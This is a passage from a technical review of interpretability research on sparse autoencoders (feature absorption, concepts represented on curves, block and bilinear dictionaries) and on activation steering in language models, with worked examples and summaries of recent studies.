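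Other differences may contribute to the gap between 0.88 and 0.974. The researchers tuned each probe's threshold to maximise its F1, whereas they counted a latent as firing at any value above zero. The autoencoders also had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, which makes hedging hard to avoid. The researchers chose this width because they expect autoencoders for language models to be too narrow as well. Increasing the random correlations lowered F1 only slightly, and a deeper hierarchy did not change which designs did best. But no reported variation removed the hierarchy or gave the autoencoders a latent for every feature, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from dependence between features rather than from narrowness, rarity or overlap.

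### Neither recovered nor merged

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) set out to map when hierarchy makes an autoencoder merge features, and found that hierarchy had almost no effect. The experiment followed a protocol from a published list of open problems. It used 256 features, arranged in 128 pairs, with random directions in 64 dimensions. In a chosen fraction of the pairs, one feature could occur only when the other did. The autoencoders were the original kind, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty.

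Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders at ten settings under the exact protocol, and another 3,300 across all 165 settings with a faster training procedure. No autoencoder recovered all the features, which required each feature to have a cosine of at least 0.95 with a latent, and none had a latent that met the definition of a merged pair. In the first 200 runs, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the cosine between a typical feature and its closest latent was only about 0.5 to 0.7. Training for twice as long at one setting changed almost nothing. At another setting, doubling the number of latents to 512 raised the share of features matched from 0.1% to 3.6%.

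The outcome was much the same when no pairs were nested, so hierarchy was not the cause. Nesting also made the child features 32 times rarer, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. The number of active latents is a better explanation. Between four and eight features were active on average, but the autoencoders used roughly 75 to 125 latents at a time, more than the number of dimensions. With that many active latents, reconstruction barely constrains their directions. This looks like an extreme case of too high an L0, and the penalties in the protocol were apparently too weak to correct it in the training time allowed.

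The result therefore does not contradict the evidence for absorption. For two nested features, theory predicts that the optimal dictionary contains the parent and the combined direction, as in the example with p and c. Autoencoders reached that solution in the four-feature experiment of Chanin and colleagues, but not here. So a proof about the optimal dictionary may be a poor guide to what training finds.

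### Correlation from one token to the next

Features can also depend on their own past. A passage about law remains about law for hundreds of tokens, yet the usual training objective is a sum over separate tokens, so shuffling the tokens' activations would not change it. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues (2025) interpret the sparsity penalty as a prior that concepts are independent over time and behave the same way throughout a text. They found that activations in language models conflict with this prior. The activations occupy more dimensions as a text goes on, and the correlations between concepts depend on the context.

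Neighbouring tokens can provide strong evidence about whether a feature is present. Suppose that a topic is present on 10% of tokens and, once present, continues to the next token 95% of the time. Without context, the odds that the topic is present are 1 to 9. If it was present on the previous token, they are 19 to 1, which is 171 times higher. An encoder that treats each token separately cannot use this evidence to interpret a weak or ambiguous reading. It may lose less information in practice, because a transformer's attention has already copied much of the context into the activation at each token.

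Slow features also incur the sparsity penalty on every token where they are active. If "law" and "judge" often occur together, a combined latent reduces the penalty by the same amount as in the example with p and c, so a general latent for legal text could fail to activate on the most typical legal words.

Lubana and colleagues proposed splitting each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a remainder that is new. Sparsity is a more plausible assumption for the remainder, since a single word usually adds only a few things to the context. Their method separated slowly changing information, such as the current event in a story, from information about the current word. It also handled "garden path" sentences, whose beginnings suggest the wrong grammatical structure, better than standard autoencoders.

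Temporal sparse autoencoders, another proposal from 2025, keep the usual decomposition but add a training term that encourages some latents to activate similarly on neighbouring tokens. This produced smoother latents for meaning and topic without noticeably worse reconstruction. Applying the term to every latent would be harmful, because many features, such as the start of a name or the end of a sentence, should be active for only one token.

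## Dictionary learning with concepts on curves

Concepts on circles and curves cause a further problem for sparse autoencoders, even when no two concepts are correlated. Specifying a position in a plane takes two numbers, but each latent provides only one. The autoencoder therefore needs several latents to represent such a concept, and it can divide the concept among them in different ways.

### Four latents or seven for the weekdays

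Suppose that a model spaces the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1. An autoencoder can span the circle's plane with four latents, whose decoder directions lie at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Two would be enough if latents could be negative. Monday, at 0 degrees, activates one of the four, and every other day activates two. The autoencoder could instead use seven latents, each pointing at one day and active only on that day.

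Both dictionaries reconstruct every day exactly, but the one with seven latents is sparser. It uses one active latent per day instead of an average of 1.9, and its L1 penalty is 1 instead of 1.27. It may also describe weekdays better, since Gupta and colleagues found that weekdays behave more like seven separate features than like a continuous circle. But a continuous concept has no natural number of latents, and training can keep lowering the penalty by adding more latents.

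The number can become very large. If only one latent may be active at each point of the circle, keeping the error below 10% of the radius takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 1% takes 315. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a general version. If a feature fills some region of directions in a d-dimensional subspace and only k < d latents may represent it at once, the number of latents needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as

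(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

With three dimensions and one active latent, each tenfold reduction in error therefore takes a hundred times as many latents.

The incentive to add directions remains even when more latents can be active. Dalili and Mahdavi also proved that under an L1 penalty, adding a direction can lower the loss even when the existing ones already span the subspace. As with merged features, the L1 penalty is smaller when one latent points straight at an activation than when two combine to reconstruct it. The proof doesn't cover TopK, which has no L1 penalty.

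### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues defined these possibilities, using "manifold" to mean the curve or surface on which a concept's values lie. An autoencoder captures a manifold if one fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it to within a chosen error. The group can have no more latents than the manifold's subspace has dimensions, so at most two for a circle and three for a helix.

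They proved that capture follows if the reconstruction error is low, some k decoder directions span the k-dimensional subspace, and no two directions in the dictionary overlap by as much as 1/(2k − 1). The same limit applies to unique sparse descriptions. The proof replaces the trained encoder with an ideal search that can use negative coefficients. Ordinary latents are non-negative, and two of them cover less than half of a circle centred on the origin, so they can't meet the definition of capture for that circle.

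When an autoencoder does not capture a manifold, its latents may tile it, each covering only part. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling:

| Regime | Latents used for the whole manifold | Latents active at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About as many as the subspace has dimensions | The same group everywhere |
| Shattering | Many | One or a few, with little overlap between regions |
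| Dilution | Many | Several, with sets that overlap from one region to the next |

The seven weekday latents are an example of shattering. Dilution is harder to interpret because several partly redundant latents respond to each stretch of the curve, and no small group of them accounts for the whole curve.

To see when each regime occurs, Bhalla and colleagues generated activations from 48 known manifolds. There were six versions of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and straight segments, placed in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active at a time. For each manifold, they picked the few latents whose directions fitted it best and measured how much of its contribution these latents reconstructed.

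This score was highest with about four active latents. When fewer were active, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and when many more were active, the autoencoders diluted the manifolds. Even the best autoencoder can't have captured the manifolds fully, because four active latents supply only four numbers. Four manifolds need about ten, at an average of 2.6 dimensions each. More active latents would have left room for full capture, but the trained autoencoders filled that room with redundant latents.

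Bhalla and colleagues then trained five sparse autoencoder designs (ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They examined concepts such as temperature, age, colour, weekdays and years. For each, they added the best-fitting latents one at a time and measured how much of the manifold the group reconstructed. If an autoencoder had captured a circle, reconstruction would have levelled off after two latents, or about four because latents can't be negative. On average it levelled off only with many more latents than the manifolds had dimensions, so the autoencoders had preserved the shapes but spread each one across many latents.

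The researchers also plotted each latent's activation against the value of the concept, much as neuroscientists plot a neuron's tuning curve. For years, the curves were smooth, local and overlapping. Most autoencoders had some latents that responded to a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. This code is fairly compact, since ten latents for digits and ten for decades can identify any year in a century. The pattern may also come partly from tokenization, because Llama 3.1 splits 1987 into the tokens "198" and "7", and the researchers took the activations at the last token.

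### Finding the latents that belong together

A latent that covers one stretch of a curve is hard to interpret without the latents that cover the rest. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar decoder directions, but latents for the same manifold can point in very different directions. In the example with seven latents, those for neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, while those for Monday and Thursday have a cosine similarity of −0.90. The four latents that span the plane are perpendicular or opposite to one another. Latents for different concepts can also have similar directions, and often do when the concepts are correlated.

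Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped latents by when they fire. They used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each latent a has a state sₐ, which is +1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't. The probability of a whole pattern of states is proportional to

exp(the sum over pairs of J_ab sₐ s_b + the sum over latents of hₐ sₐ)

The number hₐ accounts for how often latent a fires overall. The coupling J_ab describes the direct relation between latents a and b. If latent b switches on and all the others stay the same, the log-odds that latent a is active rise by 4J_ab. An ordinary correlation does not hold the other latents fixed, so latents for invoices and meetings may be correlated merely because both topics occur in business texts. If another latent tracks business texts, the coupling between the first two can still be close to zero.

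Latents that capture a manifold fire together, so their couplings are positive, while latents that shatter it exclude one another and have negative couplings. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings. The researchers therefore looked for groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign. In the artificial data, these groups matched the true manifolds, most clearly with about 8 to 16 active latents.

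In Llama, the researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three concepts, as did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does. Decoder similarity and ordinary correlation failed. The test was small and gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure. When they applied the method to a whole autoencoder, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one they had not looked for, which tracked measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts.

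Mutual exclusion is difficult to detect between rare latents. If two latents each fire on one token in 10,000, they would fire together by chance only about once in 100 million tokens, so never seeing them together means little without a very large sample. Correlated concepts also remain a problem. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested two other ways of grouping latents by their firing on artificial manifolds. When they made concepts occur together, the average R² of the recovered manifolds fell from 0.65 to 0.59 with one method and from 0.60 to 0.41 with the other. They had also tried several methods on image models, including one based on Ising couplings, with little success.

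### What each encoder can separate

The encoder determines whether a latent can respond to just one stretch of a curve. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out which activations can make a latent fire in each encoder design. With a ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. If a model stores "cold", "mild" and "hot" at 1, 2 and 3 along a line, no such latent can fire on "mild" alone.

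The weekday latents show how this restricts tiling. With a ReLU, a latent for Monday could compute

ReLU(2.66 × (x · f) − 1.66)

where f is Monday's direction. This gives 1 for Monday and 0 for every other day. But if the model writes the day at half strength, no latent fires at all. At double strength, Monday also activates the latents for Sunday and Tuesday.

A TopK encoder avoids this problem because it compares latents. If only one latent may be active, the latent whose direction is closest to the activation has the largest entry, whatever the strength. TopK therefore relies on concepts differing in angle. Bhalla and colleagues saw these different boundaries when they mapped which latent responded most strongly in each part of the weekday space in Llama.

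TopK also assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents. Hindupur and colleagues tested this with five clusters, whose points varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% of the variance only when more latents were active than the cluster had dimensions. The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

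Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE to avoid both assumptions. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space rather than a direction. The encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to every prototype and converts the distances into non-negative weights that add up to 1, most of which are zero. A latent is active only near its prototype. In a two-dimensional test, a flat boundary could separate one cluster from the rest of the data but couldn't separate another. SpaDE had latents that identified each of these clusters with an F1 of 1.0. On the second cluster, the F1 of the ReLU and JumpReLU latents never exceeded about 0.5.

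These tests used data with one concept at a time. Bhalla and colleagues proved that prototypes can't separate concepts that add together, because each prototype must lie near a complete activation and so represents a combination. Seven weekdays and ten colours could require 70 prototypes, whereas 17 separate latents would be enough. On Llama, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, compared with roughly 85% for most of the other methods.

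### What happens as dictionaries grow

If an autoencoder can always lower its loss by covering a common curve more finely, adding latents may do little to help it find rare concepts. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) analysed this as dividing N latents among features. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. The best division gives each new latent to the feature where it lowers the average loss most.

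If β is larger than α, the loss on each feature falls quickly, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, this number grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. A single common manifold can cause this. In one simulation, every other feature needed just one latent, yet a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features because nearly all the remaining latents went to the manifold.

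To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial spheres. When every point was at the same distance from the centre, the loss on some spheres kept falling until the autoencoder had over 10,000 latents, and β was about 0.05 for spheres with six to eight dimensions. When the distance, which represents the feature's strength, varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, as in the dictionary with four latents for the weekdays. The researchers consider varying strength more realistic, and see this result as the best argument that manifolds are harmless. But they tested only ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, whose flat boundaries make tiling difficult when strength varies. A TopK encoder can tile at any strength, so the result may not apply to it.

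The evidence about α is less clear. In two of the Gemma Scope autoencoders, the latents' firing rates fell with rank as power laws with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. Michaud and colleagues take this to mean that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative and rule out the harmful case. Neither reading is reliable, because a latent's firing rate may differ from that of any real feature.

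If latents tile a manifold finely, many of them should also have nearly identical decoder directions. In some Gemma Scope autoencoders, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their own. In the one autoencoder the researchers examined closely, these neighbours never fired, so the pairs were not tiling a manifold. Many more latents had close neighbours in an image network, but some of these may have been duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent.

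The results for Gemma are good evidence against very fine tiling of circles. They are weaker evidence against tiling of manifolds with more dimensions, where latents can remain further apart. If 10,000 latents were spread over a sphere in eight dimensions, nearest neighbours would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.9.

Manifolds could also explain why wider dictionaries help more at some layers than at others. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) used 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders to estimate how quickly error falls with width at each of the 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. They compared this rate with the activations' curvature and intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways in which nearby activations vary. In the larger model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the differences between layers. Together, the two measures predicted this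 rate in held-out blocks of layers better than depth alone did, with an R² of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other.

Curvature and dimension rise and fall together in these models, so Zaher and colleagues also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial manifolds where the two varied separately. For manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension accounted for 82% of the variation in how quickly error fell with width, and curvature for 9%. For the error that remained at the largest width, curvature accounted for 51% and dimension for 23%. The autoencoders reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

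Curvature is therefore a plausible cause of the reconstruction error that persists in wide dictionaries. But Zaher and colleagues measured the curvature of all the activations at a layer together, not of individual concepts. A sum of straight features also departs from a flat surface wherever a feature switches on or off, so high curvature at a layer doesn't prove that its concepts lie on curves.

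### Units with more than one dimension

A more direct solution is to let each unit of the dictionary have several dimensions. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) introduced the block-sparse featurizer, which replaces single latents with blocks of directions. In the simplest version, the encoder computes a vector with a few entries for each block and keeps the k blocks whose vectors have the largest norm. Entries can be negative, and there is no penalty on how many are non-zero within a block. One block with two directions can therefore represent the whole circle of weekdays at any strength, and tiling the circle would not make the representation sparser.

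On artificial sums of manifolds, matching each manifold to its best block gave an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.53 for the latents of a TopK autoencoder. The comparison favours blocks because a single latent can't reconstruct a circle, however good the dictionary is.

Fel and colleagues also measured how many bits each method needs to describe an activation from the image model DINOv3 to a fixed accuracy. Blocks save bits because identifying one block replaces identifying several latents. Recording which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes 78 bits, while recording which 30 of 3,000 latents are active takes 239. Blocks with two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. When the researchers allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block effectively used only about three.

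In InceptionV1, an older image network, researchers had found separate neurons for curved lines at different angles. A single block responded to all the angles. Waves that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn together made up 89% of the variance in its contribution.

Independent tests by Jerpelea and Ananthram were less favourable. They used 128 artificial features, half straight and half curved. Blocks reached an average R² of 0.77, compared with 0.65 for the better method of grouping latents, and correlations between features did not lower their score. But some features split between two blocks that covered nearly perpendicular parts of the same manifold, even when there was exactly one block per feature. A new selection rule, which stops overlapping blocks from firing together, raised the share of manifolds recovered well from 77% to 90%. In real image models, most features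 were still spread over several blocks.

Blocks can also merge features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three straight features in a single three-dimensional block. A block that uses three dimensions may therefore hold several separate features rather than one three-dimensional concept, and the average that Fel and colleagues measured could include blocks that merge features. Testing whether a block's contents are irreducible, as Engels and colleagues define the term, would help distinguish the two cases.

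For language models, Dalili and Mahdavi built a similar autoencoder that also penalises groups for using more dimensions than they need. In Mistral 7B, one of its groups represented all 12 months as a ring in calendar order, while an ordinary autoencoder spread the months over many latents. In GPT-2, their autoencoder showed less absorption than an ordinary one of the same size but reconstructed activations less well.

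Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, changed the latents themselves. Each latent in their autoencoder is a weighted sum of squared dot products. For the weekday circle, with perpendicular axes w₁ and w₂, it can compute

(w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)²

This equals 1 for every day because cos² + sin² = 1, so one latent detects the whole circle. The two dot products then identify the day. The autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of entries in x rather than x itself, so it can't distinguish x from −x.

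In a small Qwen 3.5 language model, latents that combined several squares reconstructed activations better than latents with only one, and five dimensions were enough to describe most of them well. Latents with no limit on their number of dimensions did better still, so low-dimensional units miss some of the structure. When Dooms and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed only 15–50% between autoencoders, but the subspaces they spanned together agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. The researchers have not yet tested whether changing these latents changes what the model does.

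## Steering: shared directions and curved paths

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, so unlike probe accuracy and reconstruction error, it can show whether a direction matters to the model's behaviour. It also requires the representation to meet stricter conditions. Adding the steering vector must change one concept on every input, the change must grow with the vector's strength, and everything else must stay the same. Correlated concepts mainly violate the third condition, and concepts represented along curved paths violate the first two.

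### From paired answers to a vector

Contrastive activation addition is a standard way to build a steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) applied it to 36 behaviours of the language model Llama 2 7B Chat, including a preference for small immediate rewards. Each question in the dataset for this preference offers a choice, such as 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The model reads two copies of the question, one ending with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. Braun recorded the activation at that letter in layer 13 of 32. The steering vector is the impatient activation minus the patient one, averaged over 250 questions.

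This average equals the difference between the two groups' means, so it doesn't depend on how the examples are paired. But using pairs ensures that both groups contain the same questions, so anything the questions alone add to the activations cancels out. If the impatient answer is A as often as B, the effect of the letters cancels out too.

While the model generates text, the researcher adds λ times the vector to the output of the same layer at every token. With λ = 1, this moves the average patient activation onto the average impatient one. Higher values make the text less fluent, and a vector has much less effect in layers far from the one it came from. Researchers usually pick a middle layer and choose λ by trial and error.

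Braun measured the effect by comparing the model's logits (the scores it converts into probabilities) for the two answers on 500 new questions. Steerability is the slope of the average difference between these logits as λ rises from −1.5 to 1.5.

### When a concept should move alone

Park and colleagues worked out which concepts a vector should be able to change separately. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not, because no word can undergo both. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis* puts the requirement for a steering vector v as a formula: *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it causal selectivity and writes it as

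Pr(z | ℓ + αv) = Pr(z | ℓ)

for every concept z that is separable from the one v is meant to change, where ℓ is the activation and α the strength.

Suppose that the unembedding vector of every female word differs from that of its male counterpart by g = (1, 0), and that of every French word differs from that of its English counterpart by l = (0.71, 0.71). Adding a steering vector v changes the log-odds of each pair by the dot product of v with the pair's difference. Adding g therefore raises the log-odds of female over male words by 1, but also raises those of French over English words by 0.71. Adding (1, −1) raises the female log-odds by 1 and leaves the French log-odds unchanged. A good steering vector must therefore be perpendicular to the unembedding differences for other concepts, just as a good probe must be perpendicular to other features' directions.

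One way to find such vectors is to use the causal inner product, which replaces the ordinary dot product of x and y with xᵀMy. The matrix M makes separable concepts perpendicular, so gᵀMl = 0. The steering vector for gender is then Mg, whose ordinary dot product with l is zero. In the example, M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 3), and Mg is (1, −1).

In practice, researchers set M to the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors, which *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes as whitening them. In the example, this gives the right M if gender and language vary independently and equally across the vocabulary. The estimate therefore relies on statistical independence to capture causal independence.

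Lee and colleagues report that Park and colleagues found the directions for gender, English-to-French translation and a country's capital to be perpendicular where the concepts were separable. But the theory covers few of the vectors that people use. It applies at the final layer, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that a concept such as truthfulness has no corresponding word pairs and that the two words in a pair can differ in several concepts.

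*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* notes that if a model represents more separable concepts than it has dimensions, no inner product can make them all perpendicular. This rules out perfect control, but the overlaps can be small in thousands of dimensions, so good control may still be possible.

### Side effects from correlated examples

A difference-in-means vector picks up concepts that correlate with the target concept in its training examples. These extra concepts can improve accuracy when the vector is used as a probe on similar data, but they cause side effects on every input when it is used for steering.

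Overlapping directions make this problem worse. Suppose the unit vectors a and b for concepts A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and correlated examples have produced the steering vector a + 0.5b. Adding a alone would raise the reading along b by 0.5. Adding a + 0.5b raises it by 1 and the reading along a by 1.25, so steering changes B almost as much as A.

Paired prompts cancel out only what the two copies share. If impatient answers are also usually more cheerful, the vector will still include cheerfulness, however many questions the researcher uses.

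### Answers that move the wrong way

On average, Braun's steering vectors made the intended answer more likely, but on about a third of questions they made it less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, so for some behaviours steering was no better than chance.

Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would be steerable. One was the average cosine between the steering vector and each pair's activation difference. If each difference consists of the steering vector plus perpendicular noise n times as long, this cosine is 1/√(1 + n²), which is 0.71 for n = 1 and 0.32 for n = 3. The other was how far apart the two groups of activations lay along the steering vector, relative to their spread. Behaviours with higher values of these measures had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved in the wrong direction.

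Vector length may explain part of this. Braun added each vector without rescaling it, and the more steerable behaviours tended to have larger activation differences, so their vectors were longer and changed the activations more.

Braun then tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors for one behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet none of the prompts was clearly best, and with each of them 29% to 43% of answers moved the wrong way. The vectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours, but not on the same questions, where results from different prompts were sometimes negatively correlated. Better prompts are therefore unlikely to solve the problem, and a behaviour need not have one steering direction. (Some of the disagreement between vectors arises because certain prompts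 end before the answer, so the activation comes from a different token.)

Braun attributes the unreliability of some behaviours to non-linear representations, which a single direction approximates badly, but the evidence is equally compatible with linear concepts that overlap. For the least steerable behaviours, the two groups of activations overlapped along the steering vector, but logistic regression found a direction that separated them almost completely. This is weak evidence that the information was there in another direction, because Braun measured the separation on the same activations that the classifier had learned from, and a near-perfect fit is easy to get with 1,000 activations of 4,096 entries each.

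### Signal and noise

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for predictors in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio,

‖μ‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative ones)

where μ is the steering vector. Across models, datasets and layers, its correlation with steerability was 0.76, and it was still 0.74 when they controlled for either the dataset or the layer. The average cosine used by Braun did nearly as well. The intrinsic dimension of the differences between pairs predicted little.

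To find out why the ratio works, they generated activations in which one known feature differed between the two groups and random other features were also active. The ratio correlated strongly (0.91) with the cosine between the steering vector and the known feature's direction, but only at −0.33 with the number of other active features and at about zero with the largest overlap between feature directions. This suggests that steering works when the vector points along the right direction, even if that direction overlaps with others.

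The artificial data leave out the most troublesome case, a feature correlated with the one being steered. The other features were equally common in both groups, so their contributions average out as the number of examples grows. A correlated feature's contribution doesn't average out, and it makes the ratio look better. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with a noise variance of 1 in each dimension, raising the correlation between A and B from 0 to 0.5 increases the ratio from 0.67 to 0.91 but turns the vector 27 degrees away from A's direction.

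A high ratio is therefore good evidence that a vector will have a strong effect, but not that it will change only the intended concept. Steerability also cannot show whether other concepts changed, because it compares only the two answers offered. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test whether the vectors damaged the model's fluency.

### Which layers respond

A steering vector with the right direction can still fail if later layers don't respond to it. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested a predictor that requires no training. It applies the model's output step to an earlier layer's activations, a technique called the logit lens, and counts how often the correct next word ranks first.

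A concept's peak score across layers predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models, in tests of 24 concepts with two possible answers each. "Continent" had a peak score of about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B. Concepts related to odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering them typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

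The score also gives reason to question the habit of steering in the middle of the network. In Gemma 2 2B, a vector meant to change the answer "London" to "Paris" worked at the late layer selected using the score but had no effect at the middle layer. Billa also measured how much steering changed the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts, and divided the intended effect by this change. For arithmetic, the ratio was 0.84 at the selected layer and 0.09 at the middle one, so late steering had a much larger intended effect relative to its side effects.

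At layer 15 of Gemma's 26 layers, a small trained network could recover more than 70% of the answers for each of the five task types Billa examined in detail, while the logit lens recovered none. Billa concludes that these layers hold the concepts in a non-linear form. But the logit lens is one fixed linear readout, so the comparison can't show whether the representation is non-linear or is linear in directions the output step does not use.

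The predictor is most useful for facts with one-word answers. Near the output, steering towards such an answer is almost the same as raising that word's logit directly. Across a more varied set of tasks, the correlation fell to 0.18 and was not significant. Refusal is an exception to the advice about late layers, because a difference in means from the middle layer steered it successfully in Llama 3.2 1B.

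### The same vector on different inputs

Predictors of how well a behaviour can be steered overall do not explain why a steering vector works on one input and fails on another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* attributes this difference to overlapping concepts, but still assumes that concepts are directions that add together.

In the paper's model, each input has an ideal vector that leads from the current activation to one that produces a fluent answer expressing the concept. This vector is the axis of a cylinder. A real steering vector, averaged over many inputs, has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part mixes the intended concept with others. The intended concept appears at a low steering strength if it dominates this mixture, but only at a higher strength, or not at all, if the others dominate.

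The paper proves that knowing the axis and the steering vector is not enough to predict which of these will happen. The three spokes from the start of this report show why. Their directions add up to zero, so adding feature 1 produces the same vector as removing features 2 and 3. Different combinations of concepts can therefore produce the same ideal vector but respond differently to the same steering vector.

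The researchers tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. For each input, they recorded the steering strength at which the concept first appeared. Inputs with similar ideal vectors did not need similar strengths (correlation −0.03). When they shrank the perpendicular part of the steering vector, the concept first appeared at a higher strength, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths.

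Both results fit the hypothesis, but they could have other explanations. Shrinking one part of a vector also shortens the whole vector, and the weaker steering would delay both the concept and the loss of coherence under almost any geometry. The steering strength an input needs could also depend on how close the model already was to expressing the concept. The proof does not assume sparsity, and if only a few concepts differ between the two activations, the ideal vector may well determine which ones they are, as in dictionary learning.

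### A straight line across a circle

Curved representations can cause steering to fail even when no other concept is involved. Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a researcher uses Thursday minus Monday as the steering vector. Adding the full vector to Monday gives exactly Thursday, but adding half of it gives a point only 0.22 from the centre, where no day lies. The table shows the results of adding the full vector to other days.

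| Starting day | Nearest day afterwards | Distance from the centre | Three days after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Thursday | 1.00 | Thursday |
| Tuesday | Thursday | 1.76 | Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday | 2.55 | Saturday |
| Saturday | Friday | 2.19 | Tuesday |
| Sunday | Friday | 1.32 | Wednesday |

The vector corresponds to neither "make it Thursday" nor "three days later". Adding it also pushes most days well outside the circle, to activations that ordinary text would not produce.

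Uncertainty about the day also moves activations towards the centre, so a point there may still be meaningful. Steering at half strength may therefore make the model behave as it does when the day is uncertain, and other parts of the activation may determine its output.

### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They took activations from layer 28 of 32, reduced them to 64 principal components, and averaged them over all questions with the same answer. Then they fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the averages. They call this curve the activation manifold.

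They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. Before fitting the curve, they took the square root of each probability, because the Euclidean distance between two lists of square roots is a standard measure of how much the distributions differ.

To steer from one value to another, they replaced the activation with each of 50 points along a path. The linear path was the straight line between the two averages, and the manifold path followed the spline. On the manifold path, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. On the linear path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, unrelated tokens were sometimes more likely than any single day.

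In the next table, the first two columns of numbers show how well distances between activations match distances along the curve of outputs. The last two show how far steering moved the outputs from that curve, so lower is better.

| Task | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, in a straight line | Deviation, manifold path | Deviation, linear path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
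| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The real curves must bend in further dimensions or have unevenly spaced points, because a circle closing on itself would not by itself make the straight-line correlations so low. With evenly spaced points on a perfect circle, straight-line distance has a correlation of 0.99 with distance around the circle for seven days, and 0.97 for 12 months.

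Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a path along the curve of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the spline more closely than a straight line did. For weekdays, months and letters, R² was 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. They confined the search to the 32 directions in which the activations varied most, which made natural-looking paths easier to find.

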